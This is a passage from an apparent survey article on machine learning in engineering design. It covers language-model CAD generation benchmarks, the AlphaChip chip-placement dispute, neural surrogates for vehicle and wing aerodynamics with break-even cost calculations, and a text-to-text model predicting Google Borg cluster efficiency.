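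To test whether the designs were useful, the researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters to write a CAD program from eight pictures of a part. They measured overlap as the volume shared by the generated and correct shapes, divided by the total volume the two cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Invented parts that built | Average overlap | Human-made parts that built | Average overlap |
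|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model before training | 6.6% | 0.184 | 5.4% | 0.131 |
| Small model after training | 82.1% | 0.747 | 61.0% | 0.377 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 72.2% | 0.485 | 66.2% | 0.344 |

The training worked, but much of the benefit disappeared on parts that people had designed. The overlap figures leave out programs that failed. If failures count as zero, the trained model and GPT-5.2 tie on human-designed parts, at about 0.23. Matching a much larger model is still useful to a company that wants a cheap tool. However, the test rescaled and rotated the shapes before comparing them, so it did not measure whether the dimensions were right.

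The automatic check has a more basic limit: it can confirm that a bracket is a proper solid, but not that it is well designed. A bracket would pass even if no screwdriver could reach its bolt holes. Ataei and colleagues say they left out manufacturing rules because these depend on the material and on whether a factory will machine, cast or print the part. They instead used the model's instructions to encourage sensible features, but nothing checked whether the parts had them.

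### Textbooks and a few hundred parts

Another way to cope with scarce data is to use what engineers have already written down. *KDH-CAD* (Gao, Yang and Zou, 2026) applies this to recognising parts, where the task is to classify a shape as, for example, a gear, a flange or a bearing.

They began with a general model of 2 billion parameters and left its parameters unchanged. For each type of part, they gave it a textbook definition, illustrations and a tutorial video, and recorded the list of numbers, k, with which the model represented this material internally. Real brackets vary far more than the ones in a textbook, so a small added network then used labelled examples to learn a correction, s, for each type:

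k̃ = k + s.

To classify a new part, the system represents pictures of it in the same way and looks for the best match among the corrected lists.

On a collection of real mechanical parts in ten categories, the new system was right 92.6% of the time after 250 labelled examples and 95.8% after 1,000. Three older networks, each trained on 8,299 examples, scored between 72% and 88%. On a second collection, the best older network scored 99.7%, nearly the same as the new system's 99.8%.

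Textbooks account for only part of the gain. The general model's original training had already made it right about 84% of the time. Choosing among ten categories is also much easier than design. The choice carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, whereas a design may need dozens of exact dimensions. Gao and colleagues say that their textbook material is not suitable for generation tasks.

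### What current models can build

Even mid-sized open models now do well on simple parts. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) tested seven of them on 97 problems involving plates, boxes, cylinders and L-shaped brackets. The four best, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 0.885 and 0.890 out of 1 and produced a shape for 96 of the problems. But the models only had to fill in a form with the type of part, its dimensions and the positions of its holes, and an ordinary program then built the shape. Their success shows that they can extract the right numbers from a description, but it is little evidence of whether they can plan a sequence of operations.

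Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, tested GPT-6 Astra on harder cases from engineering practice. In 12 of them, the model had to create a part or mechanism from text, which sometimes described only its function. All 12 designs met every requirement on the researchers' list, and 11 consisted of valid solids. Some had gaps where pieces should have joined, or components that did nothing, but they still received full marks because the list did not cover these faults.

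Engineering drawings caused more trouble when the parts had to fit together. Of three sets of parts, one assembled correctly, one had overlapping parts, and one could not be assembled.

The most revealing test was whether the model's CAD files could be edited. Zou and colleagues gave the model, which is among the best available, 11 finished shapes and asked for CAD files with a full history. It produced all 11, but five contained invalid solids. The researchers then made ten changes of dimension to each of the other six, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. Only four of the original 11 files were valid and still worked after all ten changes. In one failure, making a housing deeper filled in its holes, because the holes did not adjust to the new depth. The second mounting plate has the same fault.

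The study is small, and it used one model. A wider comparison comes from three authors at gNucleus AI, a company that develops AI for CAD. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks in September. Each score combines the similarity of the shape, g, with a mark for the specified dimensions, s. On a task with ten or more dimensions, s starts at 1 and loses 0.1 for each dimension that is wrong or missing, so ten such faults bring it to zero. The score is the harmonic mean of the two,

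2gs/(g + s).

A design with every dimension right but a shape similarity of 0.265 therefore scores 0.419 overall, and a design that scores zero on either measure scores zero overall.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0%. It scored 84.7% when it rebuilt parts from engineering drawings, 50.9% when it created them from text, and 39.7% when it had to create a part and then a modified version. GPT-6 Astra did best on this last kind of task, with 44.4%. Scores there are lower partly because a task earns nothing if either version fails. Still, no system earned any points on five of the 30 create-and-edit tasks.

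Two of the creation tasks show how uneven the systems are. One called for a thin plate with 18 openings and 86 specified dimensions, the other for a forked connector with 44 dimensions. Claude Opus 5 built the connector perfectly but scored zero on the plate, while Claude Fable 5.1 built the plate almost perfectly but scored 0.419 on the connector. Each system had only one official attempt, so chance may have affected the results, but an engineer relying on such a system would face the same unpredictability.

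These percentages do not measure how many parts are usable. The scoring is strict, so a part with a 1% volume error earns nothing for volume, and a part with the correct shape can lose points if it was built in a different way. But a high score does not show that a part would work or that a factory could make it.

Progress has been fast but uneven. Opus 5.5 scored 22 percentage points higher than Opus 5 on drawings, but only about three points higher on create-and-edit tasks and one on creation. Companies also no longer have to send confidential parts to an outside provider. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) reports that an open model of 27 billion parameters, running on a company's own machines, led five benchmarks for turning surface scans and similar meshes into editable programs.

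### Writing a chip as code

Chip designers describe most digital circuits in code, using a hardware description language such as Verilog. The line `assign y = a & b;` describes a gate whose output y is 1 only when a and b are both 1. Another line, `always @(posedge clk) count <= count + 1;`, describes a counter that goes up by one at every tick of a clock. Each line describes a piece of circuit, and all the pieces work at the same time, unlike lines of software, which a processor carries out in order. A synthesis program translates the code into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them.

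A simulator can compare a circuit's outputs with the required ones before anyone makes a chip. For a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers, it can try all 256 combinations. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, so engineers test a sample or use software that proves the circuit equivalent to its specification. Both checks are automatic, like a test suite for software, and a model could train on the results.

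Training data for chip design are scarce because chip companies earn their money from their designs and publish few of them. Some open designs exist, including a processor called Ariane, but there is far less public material than there is for Python. It is unclear how much this shortage holds models back. Zhou and colleagues found a low average score when they tested models on specialised languages, including Verilog, but that average doesn't show how the models did on Verilog in particular.

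A circuit that computes the right answers can still be too slow or use too much power. Its speed and power use depend partly on where its components sit on the chip, and machine learning's most public dispute has been about this placement.

### The dispute over learned chip placement

After synthesis, designers must place the components. Macros, large blocks that are often memories, are the hardest to place. A chip may have hundreds of them, and a poor arrangement leads to long wires, which delay signals and waste power.

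In 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a learned method in *Nature*, which Google later named AlphaChip. A neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time. Another program then arranges the small components around them, and the system calculates a cost that stands in for the quality of the finished chip:

cost = wire length + ½ density + ½ congestion.

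Each term is a normalised score, and density and congestion measure how crowded the components and the wires are. The network's reward is the negative of this cost. The network receives it only after placing the last macro, so in a design with 133 macros it gets one reward for 133 decisions. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts, and proposes learning a better reward from the layouts of human experts.

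The *Nature* paper reported that the method produced layouts in less than six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google has since used the method for its AI chips and Axion processors, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

Critics asked whether older methods would have done as well. The most detailed comparison is by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, who have since extended it. One of their rivals to AlphaChip was simulated annealing, a decades-old method that learns nothing. It starts from some arrangement and tries random moves, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every move that lowers the cost, and keeps a move that raises the cost by Δ with probability

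e^(−Δ/T).

The "temperature" T falls during the run. In this study it began at 0.005, where the program accepts a rise of 0.005 about 37% of the time. By the end, it was so low that the program rejected practically every rise. Accepting some bad moves early helps the program escape mediocre arrangements. The researchers ran 80 copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the weaker ones with copies of the best eight.

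They then used commercial software to complete the wiring of every layout. The table gives the total wire length for three open designs in an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process, relative to 100 for Google's pre-trained AlphaChip. Lower is better.

| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool Group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 93 | 144 | 106 |
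| Simulated annealing | 80 | 87 | 102 |
| Commercial tool from Cadence | 81 | 70 | 91 |
| Human experts | 94 | 78 | 96 |

Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing process, AlphaChip's chips missed their timing targets by less than those from simulated annealing in six cases, but annealing gave shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip also needed far more computing. For BlackParrot, Cheng and colleagues put the computing time at about 21,500 processor-hours for AlphaChip, 900 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial tool.

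The same data show that the cost AlphaChip was trained to minimise was a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip. On MemPool Group, AlphaChip reached a cost of 1.108, compared with 1.581 for the commercial tool and 1.715 for the human experts. Yet the tool and the experts both achieved shorter wires and better timing.

Google rejected an earlier version of this comparison. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) argues that the critics did not run the method as described in *Nature*. Among other objections, it says they skipped pre-training (training the network on other chips first), used too little computing power, and tested on outdated manufacturing processes.

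Cheng and colleagues answered with new experiments that started from the pre-trained network Google released in August 2024. They doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. On the one test design that Google had made public, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's published run, which suggests that they set the method up properly. Simulated annealing scored better still. But they could not repeat Google's original pre-training, because it used private chip designs, so they could not test the system as Google uses it internally.

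Kahng, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, also wrote a commentary praising it. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that *Nature* added an editor's note about the paper and retracted the commentary a day later, after Kahng's assessment changed. Igor Markov, who worked for Synopsys, a competitor in chip-design software, then argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting undermined the paper. The article's publisher has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

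*Nature* removed its note in September 2024 and published an addendum with more detail on the method. Google says the journal's investigation "found entirely in our favor", according to Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. The article also reports that the chip company MediaTek announced plans to use AlphaChip.

AlphaChip has been used in real products, which shows that it produces workable layouts but not that it is better than the alternatives. The public evidence on that comparison favours the critics, since Google has published no results on the shared test designs. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher, told Communications of the ACM that Google could run those tests itself and would astonish everyone if AlphaChip worked as promised.

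### Is scarce data to blame?

Chip placement is evidence against the idea that machine learning struggles with engineered systems mainly for lack of data. Google had few chips to learn from, but its network could generate as many practice layouts as its computers allowed, and a program scored each one. Conventional methods still did as well or better. One reason is that an automatic score helps every method that can search, and chip designers had spent over half a century improving such methods. When language models learned to write software from a description, there was no comparably strong conventional method for the task. The other reason is that a good placement score is much weaker evidence of a good chip than passing a good test suite is of a working program.

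For mechanical parts, the shortage of data is more plainly harmful. Models improved greatly when Pyatov and colleagues gave them operations that earlier collections lacked. Zero-to-CAD supplied about a million examples, but its benefits shrank on human-made parts, so the number of designs cannot be the only problem. Its designs lack the reasons behind a real part, such as the load it carries, the neighbouring part it must clear and the machine that will make it. Real CAD files often omit these too. A chip's specification defines what the circuit must output, but the file for a bracket rarely records what will hang from it, so an engineer must supply that information before simulation can test the bracket's strength.

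People can write such tests for particular parts. Chen, Xia and Mao describe CAD-bench, a benchmark that uses simulation to check whether threaded parts fit and gear trains turn, but it has only 17 tasks. Software test suites also take work to write, but programmers have already published a huge number of them.

Nobody has trained a model on a million industrial design histories, so it is hard to tell whether missing data or missing checks limit models more. Training models to edit parts could help answer this. Zou and colleagues changed the dimensions by hand, but a program could change one number, rebuild the part, and check that the solid is still valid and the holes are still open. Training on that check would need no confidential files. If it made models much better at editing, the lack of checks would look like the larger obstacle, and if it did not, there would be a stronger case that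 the obstacle is scarce data.

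## How well can a network stand in for an engineering simulation?

Training data for airflow are expensive but not secret. A simulator can calculate the air pressure on any car body design, so a company can generate as many examples as it will pay for and check every prediction against the simulator. If a lack of data and of ways to check predictions were the only obstacles, networks should do well at this task.

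### What a fluid simulation computes

Engineers simulate airflow with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how pressure and friction accelerate each small parcel of fluid. Turbulent air contains eddies too small and short-lived for most simulations to follow, so the usual shortcut is to solve only for the average flow. Write the velocity as an average ū plus a fluctuation u′. For a steady average flow of air with density ρ and viscosity μ, the equations become

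ρ(ū·∇)ū = −∇p̄ + μ∇²ū − ∇·(ρ⟨u′u′⟩),

where p̄ is the average pressure and the angle brackets mean an average over time. The last term is the effect of the eddies. It does not follow from the average velocity, so engineers estimate it with a separate formula, called a turbulence model. The whole method is known as RANS, for Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes.

The program divides the air around the object into cells, starts from a guess, and corrects the velocity and pressure in each cell until they satisfy the equations closely enough. In *Ground-Wing*, Cenzato, Karch and colleagues (2026) simulated the front wing of a racing car with about 28 million cells and 1,000 rounds of correction. Each run took 560 seconds on 320 processor cores, or about 50 core-hours. Whole cars need more computation. In *CarBench*, Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025) report that DrivAerNet++, a public collection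 of 8,150 car simulations, took more than three million processor-hours to produce, or about 370 per car.

Simulations are approximate too. Those in DrivAerNet++ differ from wind-tunnel measurements by up to 3% for one body style and up to 5% for the others. A surrogate trained on them reproduces this error and adds its own.

### From a shape to a pressure field

A typical car surrogate takes the coordinates of about 10,000 points on the body and predicts the pressure at each. Training works as it did for the beam, with the simulator's answers in place of measurements. To get the drag, an engineer adds up the forces on small patches of the surface:

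D = Σⱼ Aⱼ(−pⱼnⱼ + τⱼ).

Here Aⱼ is the area of patch j, pⱼ the pressure on it, nⱼ the backward component of the direction it faces, and τⱼ the backward friction per unit area.

The pressure at the tail depends on the shape of the whole car, so each prediction needs information from distant points. PointNet, an early design, processes every point separately and then shares a single summary of the shape. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can pass much more detailed information between points. Neither has to calculate the airflow away from the body or make a thousand rounds of corrections. On one graphics processor, the transformers in CarBench took about 30 milliseconds for 10,000 points, and one family of them took one to two seconds for all the roughly 455,000 points on a simulated car.

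The standard score is the relative L2 error,

ε = √(Σⱼ(p̂ⱼ − pⱼ)²) / √(Σⱼpⱼ²),

where p̂ⱼ is the predicted pressure at a point and pⱼ the simulated one, both measured relative to the undisturbed air. Suppose a surface has two points with pressures of 300 and −400, and the network predicts 330 and −360. The errors are 30 and 40, so ε = 50/500 = 0.1. A network that predicted zero everywhere would score exactly 1.

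### Cars like the training cars

Elrefaie and colleagues compared eleven networks on 1,154 cars held back from training. These are some of their results:

| Network | Parameters | Relative L2 error |
|---|---:|---:|
| PointNet | 1.7 million | 0.380 |
| PointNet, enlarged | 32.6 million | 0.244 |
| PointTransformer | 3.1 million | 0.191 |
| Transolver | 2.5 million | 0.150 |
| Transolver, enlarged | 7.6 million | 0.146 |
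| AB-UPT | 6.0 million | 0.136 |

The networks' design mattered more than their size. Transolver, a transformer built for physical simulation, had a much lower error than a PointNet thirteen times as large, and tripling Transolver's size barely reduced its error. AB-UPT's lead is less secure than it appears in the table, because its developers supplied the trained network. When Elrefaie and colleagues trained the same design themselves, using only the benchmark's data, the error was 0.154, slightly worse than Transolver's.

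An error of 0.136 is easier to judge in physical terms. The simulated cars travel at 30 metres per second, so air brought to a standstill at the front bumper has a pressure of ½ × 30² = 450 in the benchmark's units, which are pressure divided by air density. AB-UPT's average error was 10.8, or 2.4% of that pressure, but at the worst 1% of points the error exceeded 78, or 17%. The biggest errors were usually near sharp curves and edges. CarBench doesn't test drag, so a designer can't use it to find out whether these local errors cancel out or add up.

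The test cars also closely resembled many cars in the training set, because a program generated all 8,150 cars by varying the dimensions of eight base models.

### Body styles left out of training

In a harder test, Elrefaie and colleagues left out whole body styles. A fastback's roof slopes smoothly down to the tail, a notchback has a separate boot, and an estateback's roof runs back to a steep rear. The shape of the rear strongly affects the wake, the disturbed air behind the car. Transolver's errors were:

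| Styles used in training | Training cars | Tested on | Relative L2 error |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Estatebacks and fastbacks | 5,374 | Notchbacks | 0.173 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | 5,388 | Estatebacks | 0.239 |
| Fastbacks | 4,265 | Estatebacks and notchbacks | 0.254 |
| Estatebacks | 1,108 | Fastbacks and notchbacks | 0.398 |
| Notchbacks | 1,122 | Estatebacks and fastbacks | 0.430 |
| Estatebacks and notchbacks | 2,231 | Fastbacks | 0.489 |

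The three best results came from training sets that included fastbacks. Those were also the three largest sets, so we can't tell from the table whether the number of cars or the mix of shapes improved the results. Size alone seems an unlikely explanation, since the worst result came from a set about twice as large as either of the two smallest. But no two rows share a test set, and fastbacks may be harder to predict. Elrefaie and colleagues suggest training models on two equally large sets with different mixes of shapes and testing both models on the same notchbacks.

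### When the simulator changes too

Every car in that experiment went through the same simulator at the same speed, but a company may want to reuse a surrogate that somebody else trained with different software. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues at Siemens and Stanford tested this in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026). They tested five surrogates trained on 436 simulations of notchbacks, from a collection called DrivAerML, on four other collections. Two contained road vehicles, and two contained simplified blocks that engineers use for research.

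For Transolver, the error on DrivAerML's own test cars was 0.042. Elsewhere its errors were as follows, with the last two columns giving its error after training on ten simulations from the new collection:

| New collection | Without new training | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DrivAerNet++ (road cars) | 1.020 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| SHIFT-SUV (sport utility vehicles) | 0.733 | 0.097 | 0.103 |
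| AhmedML (simplified bodies) | 1.041 | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| WindsorML (simplified bodies) | 0.794 | 0.255 | 0.427 |

Without new training, the surrogate was slightly less accurate on DrivAerNet++ than a prediction of zero everywhere, even though these cars look much like the ones it had learned from. Nerrise and colleagues scaled all vehicles to the same length, sampled 1,024 points from each surface, and measured how far points on one vehicle lay from the nearest points on another. The typical DrivAerNet++ car was 0.020 body lengths from its closest DrivAerML training car, compared with 0.018 for DrivAerML's own test cars. This measure would miss small differences in the mirrors or wheels because, by a rough estimate, two random samples of that size from the same car would be about 0.02 apart.

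The two collections also simulate airflow differently. DrivAerML used about 160 million cells per car and a method that follows the larger eddies over time, while DrivAerNet++ used about 24 million cells and steady RANS. DrivAerML's cars travel at 38.9 metres per second, which gives pressures about 1.7 times as high as at 30 metres per second. Rescaling can correct for speed, but no simple factor converts the results of one turbulence model into those of another.

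Nerrise and colleagues separate the two kinds of difference in an inequality. Let E_old be a surrogate's average error on a chosen mix of the old simulations and E_new its average error on the new ones. Then

|E_new − E_old| ≤ L·W + δ.

W is the average distance between the two sets of shapes when they are matched as closely as possible, and L limits how fast the error can change with shape. δ limits how much the surrogate's expected error can differ between the two collections for the same shape. A company can reduce W by adding cars that resemble the new ones, but adding more shapes from the old simulator will not reduce δ. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so it cannot show which difference caused a particular failure. Running the same cars through both simulators would help identify the cause.

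With ten new simulations, fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing network on new examples, beat training the same network from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons. These covered five surrogates, four collections, and predictions of both pressure and friction. On three of the four collections, Transolver predicted pressure better after fine-tuning. On all four, GeoTransolver, a newer version with a lower error on the original cars, predicted pressure better when trained from scratch. Its pressure error on WindsorML was 0.244 after fine-tuning and 0.173 from scratch.

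Fine-tuning also made the surrogates less accurate on their original task. After Transolver was fine-tuned on DrivAerNet++, its error on the original cars rose from 0.042 to 0.350. Mixing old simulations into the new training data kept that error to 0.072, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new cars. Nerrise and colleagues developed a more selective version of this mixing, which raised the error on the original cars to 0.096 but caused no loss of accuracy on the new ones.

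Transolver, trained from scratch on DrivAerNet++, made most of its improvement within the first ten simulations. Its error was 0.504 after one simulation, 0.215 after ten, 0.180 after 40 and 0.175 after 80. In CarBench, with thousands of training cars, its error was 0.150. The comparison is rough because Nerrise and colleagues used a subset of DrivAerNet++ and only ten test cars. Still, it suggests that a surrogate learns the broad pattern of pressure from a few dozen cars and then improves very slowly with more data.

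### Better results on a narrow family of wings

Surrogates were far more accurate on Cenzato and colleagues' racing wings than on cars. The training set contained only 547 simulations of 138 wings, but the best network, AB-UPT, predicted the lift and drag of new wings with average errors of 0.85% and 0.89%. Its relative L2 error for pressure was 0.026, about a fifth of the best result on cars.

These wings form a much narrower family. Each case combines five continuous dimensions with one of 12 cross-sections and one of four heights above the ground. The researchers spread the samples across this range and added more where lift and drag changed fastest. They also chose angles at which the air stays attached to the wing. Behind a car, the air breaks away into a turbulent wake, which is probably much harder to learn.

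The errors grew on wings less like those in the training data. On wings with 15 new cross-sections, AB-UPT's average drag error rose to 4.5%, while the error of GeoTransolver, the next-best network, rose from 3.2% to 19.0%. Eleven of the new cross-sections were just averages of two from the training data. In another test, the researchers retrained the networks and tested them on a set in which half the wings had unusually high or low drag, and AB-UPT's lift error rose to 2.8%.

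Designers often care more about which of two wings is better than about the exact forces. AB-UPT correctly predicted which wing had more lift for 99.0% of pairs of test wings. Its estimate of the difference in lift was within 10% of the true value for 81.8% of pairs. Many of these pairs were very different wings, so accuracy may be lower in the last stages of a design, when engineers compare nearly identical shapes.

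### Are surrogates really faster?

The case for replacing a simulation with a network depends on speed, and claims about speed have often been misleading. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that used machine learning to solve fluid equations. They found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had compared the network with a weak solver.

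They applied two rules. The first is to compare the network and a standard solver at equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver can run many times faster on a coarser grid, so an inaccurate network should be compared with a coarse, fast simulation rather than the precise one that produced its training data. The second is to use a solver that is efficient for the problem.

McGreivy and Hakim then used stronger solvers to repeat the comparisons from ten papers, and the standard solver outperformed the network in seven of them. One network went from 24 times faster than the solver to ten times slower. Another, the widely cited Fourier neural operator, was still faster, but its advantage fell from a reported figure of as much as a thousand times to seven times.

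The published record also seemed to leave out failures. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 80% reported it in the abstract. Physics-informed networks were already known to be slower than standard solvers for such problems, but in a sample of 60 papers on these networks, only 8% of the abstracts compared the two.

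McGreivy and Hakim left RANS simulations out of their review, so the 79% figure does not cover the car surrogates. The figure also depends partly on their judgement of which solvers are efficient. But their first rule also applies to cars. A surrogate with an error of 0.15 may be thousands of times faster than a detailed simulation, but not thousands of times faster than the fastest simulation of equal accuracy.

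Later comparisons have been more favourable to the networks. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared networks with suitable standard solvers on three problems, including the pressure on vehicles. They did not count the computation needed to train the networks or produce the data. On all three problems, the networks were much faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the solvers did better when high accuracy was needed. In one problem, water seeping through rock, eight times as much training data reduced the network's error only from 0.0092 to 0.0049. At that rate, halving the error takes about ten times as much data. The solver can reduce its error by using a finer grid.

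Huang and Stuart's comparison describes a surrogate that people use so often that the time spent generating its data and training it no longer matters. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) objects that headline claims often leave this time out. The original Fourier neural operator paper, for example, omitted about 12 hours.

### When does a surrogate pay for itself?

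Suppose a team runs n simulations to train a surrogate, at a cost of C_sim each, and spends C_train on the training itself. Each prediction then costs C_pred. Without the surrogate, the team would have used the cheapest equally accurate simulation, at a cost of C_alt. The surrogate breaks even after

N\* = (n·C_sim + C_train) / (C_alt − C_pred)

predictions. If the team makes fewer, the training simulations cost more than the surrogate saves. If a prediction costs as much as the alternative simulation, the surrogate never breaks even. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) gives a simpler version for cases where predictions are almost free and the alternative is the original simulator: N\* is about n + C_train/C_sim. A surrogate that learned from 700 simulations must therefore replace more than 700.

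Cenzato and colleagues' main experiment on racing wings used 690 simulations, including those for checking the networks, at about 50 core-hours each. Suppose a racing team wants to examine 500 new wings at four heights, or 2,000 cases, all within the range of the training data. Suppose also that training takes as much computing time as another 100 simulations, that predictions take none, and that a coarser simulation is as accurate as the surrogate and takes a quarter of the computing time of a full one.

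| Method | Cost in full simulations | Core-hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full simulation of every case | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Surrogate | 790 | 39,500 |
| Coarser simulation of every case | 500 | 25,000 |

The surrogate becomes cheaper than full simulation after 790 cases, but it takes 3,160 cases to become cheaper than the coarser simulation, so this team would lose money by choosing it over the coarser one. If the designers adopted new cross-sections that required more training simulations, the surrogate would need even more cases to break even.

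The result depends heavily on what is assumed about the coarser simulation. In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy solvers lose on coarser settings and calculated break-even points for eight networks. On simple test problems, where a simulation can take less than a twentieth of a second, networks often needed hundreds of thousands of predictions to break even. On a harder problem, air or water flowing past several obstacles, they typically needed a few thousand. Coarser simulation was of little use there, because making the solver even 10% faster sharply increased its error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks become more worthwhile as problems get harder, even though the networks' errors increase. This conclusion is more hopeful than McGreivy and Hakim's, although the study didn't test shapes or flows unlike those in the training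 data.

A team can also generate its training data with less computation. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026) trained surrogates for two-dimensional wing sections on a mix of coarse and detailed simulations, which cut the computation needed for the data by a factor of about 2.4 at a relative L2 error of 0.02. If the racing team could save as much, its surrogate would take as much computation as about 390 simulations and would beat even the coarser alternative. Accepting a larger error would save more, because Transolver improved slowly after its first 40 cars.

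Some engineers keep the solver and let a network do only part of the work. *Accelerating Kinetic Fokker-Planck Simulations* (2026) describes one such system, for very thin gases. Each simulation ran only 1.22 times as fast, but the paper reports that about 26 runs saved enough computing to make up for all the data and training, which had needed little. In *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (2026), the network supplies a starting guess, and the solver corrects it until it reaches its usual accuracy. The network learned from 24 quick simulations on coarse grids and broke even in computing time after about four detailed simulations on one set of shapes and eleven on another. A poor guess mainly adds computing time, whereas a poor prediction from a network used without a solver can go straight into a design.

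## Can a network predict or replace a running computer system?

Engineers also simulate computer systems, and a single simulation can take even longer than one of airflow. Google uses software called Borg to assign jobs to the machines in its data centres, and simulating Borg's decisions once takes between 1 and 18 hours. Programmers wrote the rules that Borg follows, so a surrogate model has to learn the mapping from inputs to outputs with little help from physics.

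### Predicting the efficiency of a cluster

Borg manages machines in groups called cells. Assigning jobs to them is a packing problem, because each machine has limited processing power and memory, and some combinations of jobs run better together than others. Google measures the result in MIPS per GCU, the millions of instructions the machines carry out per second for each "Google Computing Unit" of processing power in use. If a better arrangement raises a cell's figure from 800 to 840, the same processing power does 5% more work.

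The simulator loads a saved copy of a real cell, assigns the jobs under chosen settings, and calculates the efficiency of the whole cell. It makes its decisions one at a time, so extra processors don't shorten the run.

Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) describe a much faster surrogate in *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*. Their network has 60 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and they trained it from scratch. Its input is a written description of the cell, including the time, the scheduler's settings, the installed hardware and the performance of recent jobs. It outputs its prediction as text too, one symbol at a time. For example, it represents 72.5 as a plus sign, the digits 7, 2 and 5, and an exponent of −1, meaning 725 × 10⁻¹.

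The researchers treated each cell in each month as a separate task, with 28,000 to 56,000 examples. Google already had the results in its logs, but producing the smallest of these sets by simulation would take 28,000 hours, even at one hour per example.

Their main score was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the true order. If no values are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

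where dᵢ is the difference between the predicted and true rank of case i, and n is the number of cases. A perfect order scores 1. If a model ranks five cases correctly except for swapping two neighbours, Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. The network averaged about 0.9 across the cells and reached 0.99 on the best.

Ranks suit Google because its engineers tune the scheduler by looking for the best settings. But the score covers cases from a whole month, so part of it may come from telling busy hours from quiet ones, which would not help anyone choose between two settings at the same moment. Akhauri and colleagues also split each month's cases randomly into training and test sets, so some test cases may closely resemble training cases.

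Predicting new cells was a harder test, but a network already trained on other cells needed only 512 examples from a new one to predict it about as well as a cell it had already learned. A network that started from random parameters did much worse with the same 512 examples. But earlier training helped the car surrogates in fewer than half of the comparisons. One likely reason is that Google used the same simulator for every cell, while the car collections came from different simulators. Each simulation takes 1 to 18 hours, so 512 new ones would take between 512 and about 9,200 hours in total, although many can run at once.

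### Why more information mattered more than a bigger network

Suppose a cell's efficiency under certain settings is 800 at noon and 900 at midnight, and a network receives the settings but not the time. Its best prediction is 850, which is wrong by 50 in both cases. A larger network, or one trained on more examples, would make the same error. Adding the time to the input removes it.

Akhauri and colleagues express this with a standard identity. Let x be the full state of the system, y its efficiency and φ(x) the part of the state that the network receives. Then

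Var(y | φ(x)) = E[Var(y | x)] + Var(E[y | x]),

where the average and the variance on the right run over all the full states that look the same to the network. The left side is the smallest average squared error that any network with this input can achieve. The first term on the right is true randomness, such as unpredictable demand from users. The second comes from missing information, and in the example it is 50², or 2,500. In the breakdown of errors that Bottou and Bousquet proposed, this belongs to E(f\*), the error of the best possible predictor.

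The experiments fit this account. Larger networks did better, but the gains levelled off at around 100 million parameters. Supplying the time made a substantial difference, as expected if people use services such as YouTube less at night. The network's squared error was about a hundredth of the minimum possible for a model given only the scheduler's settings. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the text format, because a table could also have included columns for the time and the hardware. Decision trees, which long did better than neural networks on tables, might then have been more competitive. But a table has no natural place for a list of jobs whose length varies.

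More text is useful only if it helps to distinguish one state from another. The average description contained the following:

| Information | Characters |
|---|---:|
| Cell name | 3 |
| Location | 8 |
| Time | 86 |
| Scheduler settings | 1,082 |
| Installed hardware | 461 |
| Performance of jobs on each machine | 268,157 |

The job records make up more than 99% of the text, but the standard network's input was limited to about 2,000 tokens, which left out most of them. Longer inputs improved the predictions, but the gains shrank beyond about 3,000 tokens, where nearly all the added text came from these records. The 86 characters that gave the time contributed far more to the predictions than their length suggests.

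### Learned indexes

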